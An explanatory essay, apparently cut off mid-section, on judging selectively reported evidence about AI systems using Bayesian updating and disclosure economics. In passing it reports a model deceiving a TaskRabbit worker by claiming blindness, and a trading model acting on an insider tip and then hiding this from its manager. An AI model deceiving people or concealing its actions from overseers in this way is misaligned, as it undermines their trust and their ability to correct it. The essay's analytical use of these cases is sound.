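# Weighing selected evidence about how AI systems behave

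## What a report about an AI system shows, and who chose it

Selected evidence reaches its audience after somebody has decided which observations to pass on. Most of what the public knows about AI systems in everyday use, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, is selected evidence. A developer publishes a safety figure, a campaign group posts a conversation that went wrong, a newspaper prints an extract from a lawsuit, or a former employee describes a test that was never made public. Each of these people and organizations is a source, meaning one that shows evidence about a system and has some interest in how others read it. Every source follows a selection rule, a procedure (often unwritten) for deciding which observations to show.

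Developers hold nearly all the raw evidence about how their AI systems behave, while everyone else works from what someone releases. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the companies that build the most advanced models have the fullest information about what those models can do and what risks they carry.

### From the act to the report

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt and asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet. He replaced sodium chloride with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning. Any such exchange passes through five stages before the public hears of it, and much can be lost along the way.

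A chatbot produces nothing until someone types, and what it produces depends on the prompt. The man wrote his own prompt here, but in a test the tester writes it. Prompting or setting up a system to bring out a particular behaviour is called elicitation. Selection can therefore begin before there is any behaviour to select from. For example, a developer that never asks its chatbot about salt substitutes will never see a bad answer about them.

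Someone records the act, or nobody does. The man's doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, and they could not retrieve the conversation. They wrote that they would "never be able to know with certainty" what he had read. As DeVerna and colleagues point out, a harmful drug generates an adverse-event report, while a chatbot exchange is visible only to the company that runs the model. Selective recording means choosing, before anyone decides what to publish, which behaviour to log or keep. (Tampering with logs afterwards is a separate problem.)

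No staff could read every conversation on a service with millions of users, so reviewers read a sample. Their findings depend heavily on the sampling frame, the full list of cases from which they draw. DeVerna and colleagues cite research in which chatbots' health answers were substantially less accurate in other languages than in English. A developer that reviews only English conversations will get results that make its system look better than it is, even if it hides nothing.

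A published report shows only part of how an AI system behaves, and that part can be selected by a rule nobody designed. The bromide story came out because the man fell ill enough to need a hospital and his doctors wrote it up. Anyone who got a similar answer and ignored it went unrecorded.

Finally, someone describes what they publish. DeVerna and colleagues write that the man made the switch "following advice from the AI chatbot", a firmer claim than his doctors could establish. The summary may well be right, but no record outside the platform supports it.

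Descriptions of a test can drift far from what happened. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) traces a much-repeated story back to GPT-4's system card, the document in which OpenAI reported its tests of the model. In the usual telling, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) and pretended to be blind. Retellings tend to omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what hints the model had.

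Nobody outside the developers can say how much these losses add up to for AI systems, but researchers could count them in one case from medicine. In *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (2018), de Vries, Roest and colleagues followed 105 trials of antidepressants. Companies must register in advance every trial they mean to use for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the agency's files include even unpublished results. The FDA considered 53 of the trials positive and 52 negative or questionable. Of the positive trials, 52 were published, compared with 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 were presented as positive in articles that omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. Most of the remaining 15 articles made a failed result sound better than it was. Of the 77 published trials, 4 were plainly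 reported as showing that the drug had done no better than placebo in that trial.

So 48 negative results were hard for readers to see. Of these, 27 came from unpublished trials, and the other 21 were obscured in published articles. A reader who asks only what a source has withheld would miss almost half of them.

### Fabrication and selection

Fabrication means presenting false data, such as an invented transcript or a made-up count, while selection means presenting true data but leaving some out. Selection at publication is called selective disclosure.

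Selecting evidence can do as much damage as fabricating it, and often does more. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates the tobacco industry's tactics. Scientists choose between action A, which works half the time, and action B, which works slightly more often, but nobody knows at the start that B is better. In each round the scientists try whichever action they favour, share the results with their neighbours in a network, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Policy makers run no tests and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist reads every result and forwards to the policy makers only those that favour A.

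A propagandist who wants to make an option, B, look bad can nearly always find some real results that do so. If B works 55% of the time and twenty scientists each try it ten times, about five of them will see fewer than five successes by chance alone. The propagandist can show policy makers only those results, without adding anything false. In a model of this process, under many settings, the scientists settled on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

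The set-up helps the propagandist because the policy makers start out doubting B and treat each forwarded result as if nobody had picked it. Policy makers who listen to more scientists are harder to fool. A reader who knows that a sender chose the evidence can also correct for that choice using likelihood ratios (how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another).

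Weatherall and colleagues conclude that misleading the public doesn't require outright fraud, which is riskier than selecting from real evidence and often less effective. Fraud is riskier because one authentic log can expose a forged transcript. Exposing a selection requires the full set of records the source chose from, which the source usually controls. The heads of six American tobacco companies agreed on their strategy in December 1953, although the industry's own research had already linked smoking to health risks. Lawsuits in the 1990s brought out the documents that historians used to reconstruct that strategy.

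In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a pure omission cannot support a private suit under Rule 10b-5(b), a securities anti-fraud rule. A half-truth, meaning a statement that is misleading because of what the speaker left out, can support one. On that reading, a company that publishes a flattering figure and withholds a worse one runs more legal risk from its investors than a company that publishes nothing.

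### Existence, rate and comparison

How much a selected observation can prove depends on the claim the source uses it to support, so the assessor first identifies what kind of claim that is.

An existence claim is a claim that a system did something at least once, such as "this chatbot told a user to double her dose of a blood thinner." One authentic record is enough to prove it, if the record includes enough context to show what led up to the answer. The selection rule hardly matters, since the event still happened even if a critic searched a million conversations to find it. The bromide case doesn't meet this standard because the record is missing. The TaskRabbit story doesn't meet it if the claim is that GPT-4 came up with the scheme unaided.

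A rate claim is a claim about how often a system does something in a stated population of uses, such as "this chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every thousand health conversations." To settle it, an assessor needs a definition of dangerous advice, a random sample from a complete list of the conversations in question, and a count. Even a large collection of transcripts can't replace that sample unless someone knows which conversations it was drawn from.

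The population is where real disputes tend to get stuck. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on triage, the judgement of how urgently a patient needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases, which the researchers varied to obtain 960 responses. In the abstract, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center reposted, the authors report that the tool under-triaged 52% of the true emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, as Pulse Today, a news site for health professionals, reported. The tool is meant for continuing conversations with follow-up questions, a spokesperson said in remarks carried by eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical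 Emergency?*

That reply is a fair objection about which cases were tested, but it doesn't undermine the count. The 52% is a rate among emergencies that clinicians wrote for a test, so it can't show how often real users get bad advice. But OpenAI holds the conversations that could answer that question.

A comparison claim is a claim that one system does something more or less than another, such as "chatbot X gives safer advice than chatbot Y." Supporting it requires putting the same questions to both systems under the same conditions and marking the answers to the same standard. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded benchmark on respiratory questions, comes close to this. Measured against urgency levels fixed in advance, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 7 of 150 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash 14 and Grok 4.1 20. If the three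 were equally good, chance would produce a spread this large about 3.5% of the time. The counts for severe under-triage were 2, 5 and 8, differences that chance could plausibly explain. Two developers' figures for their own products would not support a comparison if each used its own questions and its own definition of an error.

The usual mistake is to treat evidence that a behaviour can occur as evidence of how often it occurs. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model managing a stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The experimenters called their result an existence proof and said they drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues observe that such caveats do not stop later writers from citing a result as firmer evidence than it is. A developer makes the reverse mistake by citing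 a low rate to dismiss an authentic transcript, since the behaviour in the transcript still happened even if the rate is correct.

### What sources gain by choosing

A developer benefits from reporting a low error figure because it helps sell the product and calm regulators. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) examined more than 7,800 filings about AI on Form 8-K, which companies listed in the United States use to announce important events. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided negative news. This suggests selective reporting but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows what mix of good and bad news candid filings would have contained.

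In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall examine what firms with such incentives do in the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries, and sort the practices into four types. The examples here come from other work on tobacco and pharmaceuticals.

- **Information generation** is influence over what research happens and how. Tobacco companies funded their own studies and published the ones that suited them.
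- **Information visibility** is control over who sees a finding, inside the firm as well as outside. The 27 unpublished antidepressant trials belong here.
- **Perceived information credibility** concerns how far people trust the evidence. In 1954 the industry's research committee sent a pamphlet casting doubt on unfavourable studies to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers.
- **Information acknowledgment** is the avoidance of admitting a risk at all. *INDRA* (2026), a paper on a search tool for industry archives, mentions seminars on "caution in writing" that tobacco lawyers organized. A firm whose staff never write down that a product is dangerous can later deny having known.

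The typology is an argument from history. Ezell and Bucknall argue that AI firms may have incentives to act in these ways, but establishing whether a given firm does so requires separate evidence.

Firms are not the only ones who select evidence about AI systems. A campaign group wins attention and new rules by publishing the worst transcripts it has, and a plaintiff needs the exchanges that bear on the injury. Insiders may want vindication, and they saw only their own part of the company. Summerfield and colleagues, who themselves work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think safety researchers who worry about AI are prone to read too much into alarming behaviour. Journalists prefer to report a strange failure rather than the many ordinary successes. Weatherall and colleagues found that even reporters who try to be "fair" to both sides of a scientific question can have the same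 effect on public belief as a propagandist.

There are also good reasons to withhold some information. Health conversations are private, some details of a system are trade secrets, and published instructions for getting past a chatbot's safeguards help people misuse it. The AAIMES Network, an international network of public AI evaluation bodies, adds in its post *What information should AI evaluators share?* that published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. It advises evaluators to withhold the sensitive content but still explain how they built and checked the data set. The same distinction applies to other sources. Privacy is a reason for a developer not to publish its users' conversations, but not a reason to withhold how many conversations the reviewers read, how they picked them and what they counted as harm.

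### An invented case

Suppose the developer of a health chatbot says that one in 10,000 conversations contains dangerous advice. A campaign group says the rate is nearer one in 100 and publishes transcripts in which the advice is plainly dangerous. A former employee says the company's internal tests looked worse than the published figure.

The developer has made a rate claim. The campaign group has made both an existence claim and a rate claim. Its transcripts can settle the existence claim if they are authentic, but they can't settle the rate claim until the group says how it got them. The former employee has made a rate claim without a number. The story involves only one system, so this claim is not a comparison, though it seems like one. It is also about a different population of questions, since internal tests often consist of hard questions written to provoke mistakes. A chatbot can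 fail many of those and still rarely make mistakes in daily use.

The developer and the campaigners may both be honest and still report different rates. The developer may count only advice that could kill, while the campaigners count anything a doctor would object to. The developer may also divide by all conversations, including those about opening hours, while the campaigners divide only by those in which someone described a symptom.

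## How to update on evidence that someone chose to show

Suppose the campaign group in the invented case publishes one conversation in which the health chatbot gave dangerous advice. The developer estimates that such advice appears in 0.01% of conversations, and the group estimates closer to 1%. How far a reader should move towards the group's estimate after seeing the transcript depends mostly on how many conversations the group searched to find that one, which the transcript doesn't include.

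The rule for such cases is to revise one's probabilities given that this source showed this evidence, not given the observation alone. For example, if a group looks for dangerous chatbot answers and publishes one, the reader should take into account the group's search and its choice to publish, as well as the answer itself.

### Bayes' rule with a term for the choice

Odds keep the arithmetic short. A reader who thinks the two rates equally likely holds odds of 1 to 1 between them, and new evidence multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

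odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the rate is 1%) ÷ (chance of the evidence if the rate is 0.01%)

When a source picked the evidence, each of those chances has to be the chance that the source would show it, which is a product of two factors:

chance that the source shows it = chance that it arose × chance that the source shows it, given that it arose

The first factor depends on the system and on how much of its behaviour the source looked at. The second factor is the selection rule written as a probability.

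Say the group typed N ordinary health questions into the chatbot and would have published a dangerous answer if it got one. The second factor is then 1 under both hypotheses, so the first does all the work. If each answer is dangerous with probability p, independently of the others, then one answer is safe with probability 1 − p and all N are safe with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one dangerous answer is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. (The questions have to be ordinary ones, because p would be some other rate if the group had written them to provoke failures.)

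| Questions asked (N) | Chance of a dangerous answer to publish, if the rate is 1% | The same, if the rate is 0.01% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.0% | 64 |
| 500 | 99% | 4.9% | 20 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1.0 |

If a reader starts at 10 to 1 in favour of the developer's figure and the group asked only one question, the transcript shifts the odds to 10 to 1 in favour of the group's figure. If the group asked 500 questions, the odds become about 2 to 1 in favour of the group's figure, and if it asked 10,000, they are still about 6 to 1 in favour of the developer's. The transcript is identical in all three cases, but it is weak evidence once the number of questions approaches 10,000, because by then even a chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations will probably have failed. The same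 arithmetic applies to a developer that runs a test many times and publishes its best score.

Usually the reader doesn't know N and has to average over the possibilities. Suppose the group seems equally likely to have asked one, 500 or 10,000 questions. The chance that it would have a transcript to publish is then about 67% if the rate is 1% and 23% if it is 0.01%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.9.

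Averaging the three likelihood ratios instead, which would give about 41, is a mistake because the transcript's existence is itself evidence of a long search. A group that asked 10,000 questions is far more likely to end up with something to publish than a group that asked one. If the developer's rate is right, the chance that the group asked 10,000 questions rises from a third to 93% once the transcript appears.

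So a group that asked only 500 questions has good reason to report that number. A reader who believes it can use a ratio of 20 instead of 2.9.

### When the choice ruins the evidence and when it does no harm

Evidence doesn't favor either of two hypotheses if its source was equally likely to show it under both, since the likelihood ratio is 1. This happens when a campaign group keeps questioning an AI system until it gets a dangerous answer, however long that takes, and doesn't report how many questions it asked.

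Grünwald and Halpern work through an old puzzle with the same structure in *Updating Probabilities*. Two of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be executed, and A asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. The jailer names B. A wrongly concludes that his chance of death has dropped from 2/3 to 1/2, because either he or C will be spared. But the jailer could have named someone whatever A's fate. If he tosses a fair coin when both B and C are to die, he names B half the time, whether A is to be spared or to die. A has learned something about B and C but nothing about himself, so his chance of death is still 2/3.

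At the other extreme, a reader can take the evidence at face value if its content played no part in the choice. Suppose the group collected 10,000 conversations, picked one at random before reading any, and committed to publishing it. If that conversation turns out to be dangerous, the likelihood ratio is the full 100. The first factor is still 1.6, because the 10,000 conversations are as likely as before to contain a dangerous one. But if they do contain one, a random pick is about 63 times more likely to land on a dangerous conversation when the rate is 1%, so the second factor is 63, and 1.6 times 63 is about 100.

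Taking a report at face value is correct exactly when the source was equally likely to make that report in every state of the world in which it is true. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random". Grünwald and Halpern present this result as a theorem and credit it to Gill, van der Laan and Robins.

*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) uses a die to show how easily the condition fails. Somebody rolls a fair die and says either "it is between 1 and 4" or "it is between 3 and 6", tossing a coin to choose when both are true. On hearing "between 1 and 4", most people would give a 3 a probability of 1/4. The right answer is 1/6, because the speaker was certain to say this after a 1 or a 2 but had only a 50% chance of saying it after a 3 or a 4.

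Grünwald and Halpern find that the condition holds rather rarely. It does hold when someone chooses a question without regard to the answer, then reports whatever the answer is. A random audit of conversations works roughly this way, unlike a search for bad ones.

### Coins and doors

The Monty Hall problem is a good test of the rule because its answer is known and most people get it wrong. A prize is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room, and the contestant may switch to door 3. Someone who updates only on the fact that door 2 is empty concludes that doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the prize.

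In the standard Monty Hall problem, the host knows where the prize is and always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick. In this example, the contestant picked door 1 and the host opened door 2. If the prize is behind door 3, he had to open door 2. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the others, and he picks door 2 half the time. The likelihood ratio is 1 to ½, or 2 to 1 in favour of door 3, so switching wins two times in three.

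Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, uses the Monty Hall puzzle to explain the rule informally in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007, reprinted on the site Read the Sequences). He changes the host's instructions but keeps what the contestant sees the same. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, and it turns out to be empty, the prize is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 3. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, switching always loses.

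Yudkowsky also describes a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, each equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky writes that the probability that the coin favours heads "could be almost anything". It depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker chose those three flips in advance, the probability is 89%. If he planned to report three randomly chosen heads whenever there were at least three, it is 59%. If he reports every head, the other seven flips were tails and the probability is 6%.

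### What people do with chosen evidence

People often fail to make this correction even when they have all the information they need. In an experiment at the University of Bonn, Enke paid participants to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150 (*What You See Is All There Is*, 2020). Each participant saw one of the six numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerized source then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding numbers from the other side only as needed to show three in total.

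Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it. Anyone who had guessed "above" could therefore work out that each missing number was 50, 70 or 90, which average 70. A control group saw the same numbers, plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing one.

In one round the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Counting the two missing numbers as 70s brings the estimate down to 110. The control group's mean answer was 109.8, while the group that had to think of the missing numbers for itself averaged 119.4.

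Enke scores neglect from 0, for a full correction, to 1, for simply averaging the visible numbers. The 74 participants who saw only the selected numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the 38 controls. About half of the participants who saw selected numbers answered in a stable pattern, and 87% of those corrected either fully or not at all, rather than partly. Feedback after earlier rounds didn't reduce neglect.

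When Enke added a one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers the source did not show, the median score fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and the mean from 0.5 to 0.3. He concludes that for many participants the missing numbers had never come to mind. In support of this, neglect rose when he made the visible numbers harder to average, although the missing ones were just as easy to infer. He got the same basic result from a fresh group of 75 and from an earlier version with fifteen draws.

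An independent experiment in Valencia only partly supports this. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) gave each participant a virtual urn in which 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and showed every red one, but showed each blue one only 10% of the time. Under that rule, more than half of the balls shown will be red even if only 10% of those in the urn are.

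Participants who knew the exact rule guessed "60%" 31.3% of the time, close to the true one in three, so they showed no sign of neglect. The figure was 53.1% for those who knew only that some draws were hidden and 56.6% for those who were told nothing about hidden draws.

Enke's participants also knew their rule, but many ignored it. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Valencia task was easier. Participants there could see all the red balls, so those who knew the rule only had to divide the number of red balls by five. López-Pérez and colleagues also suspect that complexity matters, but they did not vary it, and they ran each condition in only one session of 62 people.

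Warnings also had different effects in the two experiments. Enke's hint worked, but telling participants in Valencia that some draws were hidden barely helped. Enke's participants already knew the rule, so once they thought of the missing numbers they could fill them in. The Valencia participants who got the warning didn't know the rule, so they couldn't work out what was missing. They were still just as confident as those who knew it, and they grew more confident over the ten rounds, even as their samples became almost impossible to explain as random draws. If that carries over to AI, a note that published transcripts "may not be representative" will do little good unless the group also explains how it found them.

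Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, report strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learn from the outcomes of others. In all these experiments, a fixed rule or other people's investments determine which evidence is hidden. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, add a person who is trying to persuade. They assigned 414 students to be senders or receivers. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow and held balls marked A to D. In the red urn 45% of the balls were As, and in the yellow urn 10%. The sender saw the urn's colour and N balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver up to K of them. Receivers earned more for accurately judging the probability that the urn was red, while senders earned more when receivers judged that probability to be higher.

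If a sender always shows the best ball available, the formula for at least one failure in N tries gives how strongly a single A ball favours the red urn. When one ball is drawn, the A ball favours the red urn by 4.5 to 1. When ten are drawn, the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1, and when fifty are drawn, it is almost exactly 1 to 1.

Receivers knew N and became more sceptical as it rose, but they still rated the red urn too likely in every version of the game. This failure is milder than the one Enke found, because these receivers at least adjusted in the right direction. A minority of senders held back their best balls when the urn was yellow, which made the evidence somewhat more informative than the theory predicts.

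### When nobody knows the selection rule

Farina and colleagues told receivers N to keep the experiment clean, and they note that in practice the receiver often doesn't know it. Grünwald and Halpern concede that the problem is sometimes harder, because nobody can list everything the source might have said, let alone assign probabilities to it. In those cases, conditioning on the source's procedure may look useless outside a laboratory.

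It is still possible to write down several procedures the source might plausibly have followed, work out the answer under each, and see which conclusions hold throughout. For the single transcript, starting from even odds:

| What the group did | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the rate is 1% rather than 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Drew one conversation by lot and published it unread | 100 | 99% |
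| Asked 500 questions and published one dangerous answer, perhaps with more in hand | 20 | 95% |
| Asked 10,000 questions and did the same | 1.6 | 61% |
| Kept asking until it got a dangerous answer | 1 | 50% |
| Asked 500 questions and published every dangerous answer, which came to one | 0.7 | 41% |

In the bottom row, the transcript counts slightly against the group that published it. At a rate of 1%, 500 questions should produce about five dangerous answers, so if a group publishes everything it found and has only one, the lower rate is a little more likely.

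The existence claim holds in every row, but the rate claim fails in the lower ones, so a reader who can't rule those out shouldn't infer the rate claim from this transcript.

Sometimes a conclusion holds even when we don't know the rule used to select the evidence. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* considers a Monty Hall contestant who has picked door 1 and has no idea how the host chooses between doors 2 and 3 when the prize is behind door 1. If the host always opens door 3 in that case, then his opening door 2 proves that the prize is behind door 3. If he always opens door 2, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. Any mixture of the two habits falls in between, so switching never lowers the contestant's chances. This depends on the host having to open a door. If he can decline, he might open one only to lure contestants away from the prize, and the advice to switch no longer holds.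 The same problem arises with evidence from campaign groups and developers, who can nearly always decline to publish.

Ignoring selected evidence altogether would be a mistake. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to dismiss whatever one dislikes, and points out that people who already know a dispute well have probably heard their own side's best arguments. A one-sided case from their opponents therefore gives them no reason to suppose that there is unseen evidence in their own favour.

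Several transcripts can also be much stronger evidence than one. Suppose the group publishes five dangerous answers from five separate conversations, all to ordinary questions. If it asked 10,000 questions, a chatbot with a 0.01% failure rate would produce five or more failures only about 0.4% of the time, while one with a 1% rate would be practically certain to. The likelihood ratio in favor of the higher rate is about 270, compared with 1.6 for a single transcript from the same search. The ratio falls to about 5 at 30,000 questions and close to 1 at 100,000. The reader therefore doesn't need to know exactly how many questions the group asked, only whether it could have asked that many. Three volunteers reading answers in the evenings would not get through 100,000 in a month, but a group that used a script to ask the questions and a second model to screen the answers could.

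## How to read what a source leaves out

A reader can correct a published transcript for the search that produced it, but when a source publishes nothing, the omission is the only evidence. Suppose the developer in the invented case reports its 0.01% figure for conversations in English and gives no figure for Spanish. Perhaps nobody tested the chatbot in Spanish, or perhaps the result was bad. Economists have worked on this problem since the early 1980s, and in the simplest version of their theory, the reader should assume the worst.

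### Why silence can mean the worst

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Imagine that a safety test grades every chatbot from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe). All five grades are equally common, and every developer wants readers to believe its grade is high. A developer can publish its true grade or say nothing.

If all developers kept quiet about their grades, which run from 1 to 5, readers would guess the average, 3. A developer with a 5 would rather publish. Once readers expect this, they know that the silent developers have grades from 1 to 4. Those average 2.5, so a developer with a 4 publishes too. The average falls to 2 and developers with a 3 publish, then it falls to 1.5 and developers with a 2 publish. Only developers with a 1 stay silent, so readers can infer their grade. Economists call this unraveling.

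A source's silence is a reliable sign of bad news only under certain conditions. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, lists three: everyone knows that the source has the information, disclosure costs nothing, and readers can verify what the source discloses. Readers must also be sceptical enough to assume the worst when a source says nothing. Reports about AI systems can fail to meet all four conditions, and each failure changes what a reader should infer.

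### When publishing is costly or hard to verify

A developer may have to edit a result on biological weapons heavily before it is safe to print. Suppose test results are spread evenly between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and the effort of publishing is as bad for the developer as a result 0.1 lower. If it withholds everything below a threshold t, readers will estimate a silent developer's result at t/2, the average of what it withholds. At the threshold, publishing and withholding are equally good for the developer, so t − 0.1 = t/2 and t is 0.2. The developer withholds the worst fifth of results and publishes the rest.

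That calculation assumes readers know the cost. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) let the cost vary and assume that only the source knows it. A silent source may then have a bad result, or a decent one that was costly to release. The cost can also be negative, for instance when a firm faces a penalty for withholding. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to company managers' published earnings forecasts. A substantial share of those forecasts were bad news, which the classical models without random costs rule out.

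Another problem is that a source can often prove each result it shows, but not that it has shown them all. Lou gives the example of a professor who wants a raise from a dean. The dean initially thinks there is a 20% chance the professor's research is good. The professor runs a lenient test that all good projects and three in eight bad ones pass. A pass raises the dean's estimate to 40%, which is enough for a small raise.

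But the professor could then run a second, decisive test in private and mention it only if it went well. A dean who sees only the first pass should suspect that the second test failed. The professor does better with a stricter first test, which only one in sixteen bad projects passes. After a pass, the dean thinks the project is 80% likely to be good, which is enough for a big raise. The professor then has nothing to gain from a second test, so the dean can believe the first. A developer that reports a pass on an easy safety test, when it could easily have run a harder one, is in the same position as the professor with the lenient test.

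### When the source may have nothing to show

Readers must know that the test took place, and this is the condition that fails most often for AI systems. Ronald Dye (1985) and then Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon (1988) analyzed the case where a source might not have a result and can't prove that it has none. In that case, a developer with a bad result can stay silent and look the same as one that never ran the test.

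Let the result again fall evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose publishing is free. The developer publishes anything above a threshold t. Silence can arise in two ways. With probability 1 − p there is no result, and the reader's best guess about the chatbot is the average, ½. With probability p × t there is a result below t, and the best guess is t/2. Weighting the two guesses gives:

reader's estimate after silence = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

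A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet, so the estimate has to equal t. Multiplying out leaves p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p

The threshold is therefore also the reader's estimate of a silent developer's chatbot.

| Chance that the developer has a result (p) | Threshold, and reader's estimate after silence | Chance that the silence hides a result |
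|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

The more confident readers are that a developer ran a test, the worse it looks when the result is missing. If they think there is only a 10% chance that the developer ran it, they should barely react. At 99%, the outcome is close to full unraveling, and the developer has to publish even poor results to keep readers from assuming worse ones.

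Bertomeu and colleagues give the equation for the case where publishing has a cost and readers are also unsure whether a result exists. With p at 90%, adding a publishing cost of 0.1 raises the threshold for publishing from 0.24 to 0.35. The developer hides more results, but the reader's estimate after silence rises only from 0.24 to 0.25, because some of the hidden results are now mediocre ones that were not worth the cost of publishing.

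In Dye's model, luck determines whether the source has evidence, but developers choose which tests to run. A developer that expects its chatbot to do badly in Spanish can skip testing it in Spanish and then truthfully report that it has no result. A low p protects the developer from the inference that it is hiding a bad result, but not from the inference that it was careless or preferred not to know.

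The same difficulty arises when readers know that evidence exists but not how much. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of hedge funds, which may trade privately before opening to investors. Investors don't know how long that period lasted, so a fund with poor early returns can omit them and present a shorter record. A developer could likewise choose a starting month that makes its published count of harmful incidents look better.

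### Dropping records from a large dataset

A source with thousands of records can publish a dataset with some of them missing. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, Gao (2023) concludes that if readers know a source might do this, it will drop observations until the rest look like the complete data of a better system.

Gao's illustration is an algorithm that predicts rain. A good algorithm and a bad one produce these mixes of results:

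| | Good algorithm | Bad algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted dry, stayed dry | 60% | 40% |
| Predicted rain, rained | 20% | 20% |
| Predicted rain, stayed dry | 10% | 30% |
| Predicted dry, rained | 10% | 10% |

Suppose the owner of the bad algorithm has 1,500 predictions. By these percentages, 600 are correct calls of dry weather. The owner keeps all of those and drops 350 of the 450 false alarms, 50 of the 150 missed storms and 100 of the 300 correct calls of rain. The remaining 1,000 predictions have exactly the mix that a good algorithm would produce. The owner drops some correct calls of rain because keeping them all would make their share too high to match that mix.

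The amount of data needed to imitate the good algorithm depends on which kind of result is scarcest compared with the good algorithm's record. Correct calls of dry weather make up 60% of that record and 40% of the bad algorithm's, so the owner of the bad algorithm needs 60/40, or one and a half times, as much data. Gao calls this ratio the distinguishability factor. Gao then adds a middling algorithm that misses only half as many storms as the good one. Oddly, its owner needs more data than the owner of the bad algorithm, twice as much as the good algorithm's record, because it misses too few storms to match that record.

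Being able to leave out data helps sources with bad news and a lot of data. It hurts sources with good news and little data, because readers can't distinguish them from imitators. In Gao's example, the reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an algorithm is good. Its owner holds anywhere from no data to some maximum amount, most often about half the maximum. If an honest owner of a good algorithm shows less than a third of the maximum, the reader's estimate falls to 31%. Showing half raises it to 57%, and showing more than two-thirds raises it to 100%, because no owner of a bad algorithm has enough data to match that. An owner of a bad algorithm who has 90% of the maximum can trim the data to 60% of the maximum and raise the estimate to 73%.

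Readers can detect this trimming if they have an idea of how many records the source should have. They can't detect it by examining the published data, as Gao points out, because the data look natural. The more certain readers are of the expected number, the less a source can gain by leaving records out.

When failures are rare, readers need a very precise count of the conversations reviewed to detect that some were left out. Suppose the health chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations and the developer reviewed 10,100 of them, finding about 101 dangerous ones. If it drops 100 of those, it is left with 10,000 conversations and one failure, which is the 0.01% rate it advertises. It has discarded only about 1% of its data, compared with the third that the owner of the bad rain algorithm had to discard. A reader who knows only that the developer reviewed "about 10,000" conversations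 wouldn't notice the omission.

Gao assumes that sources can omit any record and that datasets are large enough that chance has no effect. Gao also assumes that readers have a correct idea of how much data a source typically has, but readers of AI safety reports seldom do.

### How people react to silence

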